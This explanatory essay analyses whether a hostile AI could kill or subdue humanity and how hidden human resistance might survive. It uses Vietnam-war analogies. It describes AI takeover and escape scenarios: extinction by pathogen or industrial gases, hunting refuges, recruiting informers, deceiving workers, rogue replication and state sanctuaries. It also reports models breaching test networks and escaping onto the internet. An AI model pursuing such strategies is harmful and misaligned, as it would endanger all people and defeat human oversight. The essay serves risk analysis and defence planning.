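Killing everyone would be difficult even for a very capable AI. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans in a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether an AI could do this deliberately. They started from the hypothesis that it could not. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes their conclusions about three threats:

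- Nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out.
- Disease could plausibly cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To kill everyone, the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
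- Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. Industrial gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could leave none, so no refuge on the surface would survive.

These conclusions are about survival, which is a much lower standard than resistance. If one person in 10,000 survived a pandemic, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors. They would have to find one another and secure food before they could fight anyone.

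*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI could take as long as it liked to kill everyone, because people would probably never regain control once they had lost it. Even a small yearly risk of discovery adds up. A refuge with a 2 percent chance of being discovered each year would have a 36 percent chance of remaining hidden for 50 years and a 13 percent chance of remaining hidden for a century.

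The objection is strong if the AI is already secure everywhere. Until it is, delay could help the people in hiding. The Viet Minh held out until Mao won in China, a victory they had done little to bring about, and people hiding from an AI that ruled only part of the world could hope for a similar change outside its territory.

A refuge built for another kind of catastrophe might be a poor place to hide from an AI, which, unlike a pandemic or a nuclear winter, could search for survivors. It could look for bunkers in building permits, purchase records and satellite images. A mountain village without networks would leave fewer records, but its fields and cooking fires would be visible from the air. Islands are easy to isolate from disease but hard to leave without being noticed, so they would suit people who meant to stay.

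### Food, medicine and spare parts

A hidden community of 5,000 people, each eating 600 grams of grain a day, would need about 1,100 tons a year. A ten-year store would weigh nearly 11,000 tons, a little under half the rice the Viet Minh gathered for Dien Bien Phu. Few groups could collect that much without anyone noticing. Farming would remove the need for a store, but the farmers would have to work in the open.

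Other supplies would run out even if the harvests were good. A village cannot make insulin or most antibiotics, and stored medicines gradually lose their strength. Petrol spoils, and pumps, radios and solar panels eventually need parts from a factory. People could live without most of these things, but they could hardly fight an industrial enemy that way.

If an AI controlled only one country, neighbouring states could deliver supplies as China did. If it controlled the whole world, refuges would have to rely on salvage and on sympathisers who still worked in the AI's economy. A resistance hidden among working people could live on local food, as the southern guerrillas did in the early 1960s, and might eat better than one in the wilderness.

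It would also be easier to betray. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests in its reply that an AI in control could order part of the population to kill the rest, and points to historical genocides as evidence that this takes little technology. The AI could presumably also recruit informers by paying or threatening them.

### Computers and networks

A resistance would also need to plan and communicate without the AI reading its messages. An ordinary company's defences probably could not keep a hostile AI out. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the UK's AI Security Institute.

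The institute then built harder tests with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

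The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing safeguards matter little here, since a hostile AI would hardly keep them on. The lack of a security team is a more important limitation, because people who noticed an intruder could disconnect machines or change the network during the attack, and they might have capable AI of their own. The test therefore does not show how long an alert and well-equipped group could hold out.

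*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* distinguishes between containing a superintelligence where it runs and stopping it when it tries to do harm. It discusses a RAND paper whose authors are optimistic that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure. If they are right, people might keep some hospitals, power stations and communications out of an AI's control. That would be more useful to a resistance than a few hidden laptops. However, people would have to install the safeguards before the takeover.

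A computer with no network connection is the safest from remote attack, but it cannot send messages. Radio messages can be intercepted, and the Americans intercepted some of Group 559's. A resistance that relied on couriers and paper would reveal less, but it would react slowly to an enemy that could coordinate thousands of machines at once.

### What an AI would need from people

An AI would have supply lines of its own. It needs chips, electricity and someone to maintain both, and today people do nearly all of that work. Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of causing it, control of the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. An AI that still depended on people would harm itself by killing the workers who keep it running.

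Robots could eventually replace those workers. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts.

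A repair usually takes several steps. If a robot succeeded at each step 61 percent of the time, it would complete all the steps of a five-step repair only 8 percent of the time. If it could retry each failed step once, that would rise to 44 percent, assuming the first failure broke nothing. A factory could not run on such robots without people to correct them.

But robots are improving quickly. Playground, a robot-evaluation company, tracks five robot benchmarks in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the three months to November 2026. Playground also found that robots were still slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. It calculates that if the recent pace continued, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest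 tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year.

Past forecasts about robots are a reason for caution. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. The researchers also put five of Anthropic's Claude models in control of a simulated robot, and the models often misunderstood their surroundings. One brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. These situations were designed to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

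An AI whose robots could do such tasks would still be far from independent. Making advanced chips takes specialised machines, pure chemicals and experienced engineers, which are spread across several countries. An AI might need human help to make chips long after robots could stack shelves.

The AI could run on its existing chips for a while. If 10 percent of them failed each year and it could not replace any, it would have 59 percent left after five years and 35 percent after ten. It would have much less time if the electricity stopped. Power stations need fuel and regular maintenance, and a large data centre cannot store enough electricity to run for long if they shut down.

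This makes an AI with a large industrial base more like the People's Army of 1975, with its tanks and pipelines, than like the guerrillas of 1965, who needed a few tons of outside supplies a day. Human workers might exploit that dependence by refusing to keep the AI running. But people need the same power stations for water, hospitals and refrigeration, so a shutdown might harm the population before it harmed the AI. The AI could also bribe workers or deceive them about what they were maintaining. A refusal would work best early, when the AI had few robots, but many people might not yet believe a takeover was happening.

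### States that might shelter an AI

An AI trying only to keep some copies of itself running would need much less, and it might find a sanctuary among people. In 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a threat model of "rogue replication", in which an AI escapes its developer's control and multiplies. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites it when discussing scenarios where an AI spreads over the internet to computers around the world and coordinates the copies.

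Some hosts would not know they were sheltering an AI. It could rent servers under a false name or break into them, and a weak government might be unable to find or remove it, much as the Lao government could not remove the North Vietnamese. Other hosts might shelter an AI willingly. Like Sihanouk, they might do it for money or because they believed it would win. They might also want technology that rival states refused to share.

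A host would not need to build its own AI. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released the files others need to run its Kimi K3 model on their own computers, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, after evaluators gave it initial access to the network. It is less capable than the models that beat Zero Energy, but its developer cannot switch off the copies that other people hold.

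Rogue behaviour has so far been brief. In an opinion article, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), the office of US Representative Ted Lieu wrote that OpenAI models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and roamed the internet unchecked for four days. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported this judgement in September and listed what AI would have to do much better before it could do so, including long-term planning, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. The later Zero Energy results show rapid progress on access.

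If an AI did spread around the world, governments would have trouble removing it. Vermeer examined three drastic options that the United States might try alone: damaging electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. He found none reliable. The first two would also cripple systems people need, and people might lose control of the third.

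A nuclear-armed host could give an AI the kind of protection that China gave Hanoi. Vermeer warns that other states could mistake an electromagnetic attack for a nuclear first strike and retaliate. Shutting down the internet would probably require other governments' consent, which a host could refuse. More limited measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, would do far less damage, but the government there would have to cooperate.

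Governments might not agree on whom to blame. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) four times ran an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might already have spread too far for an effective response. American analysts took years to settle how many weapons were passing through Sihanoukville, and officials facing a fast cyberattack would have far less time to find out who was sheltering the AI.

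A state that willingly hosted an AI could still change its mind and shut down a data centre it controlled, as Lon Nol closed the port of Sihanoukville. Vermeer recommends that states plan and coordinate before a crisis, which would make it easier to persuade a host to act quickly. But an AI with copies elsewhere would lose only one of its refuges, just as Hanoi still had the trail after the port closed.
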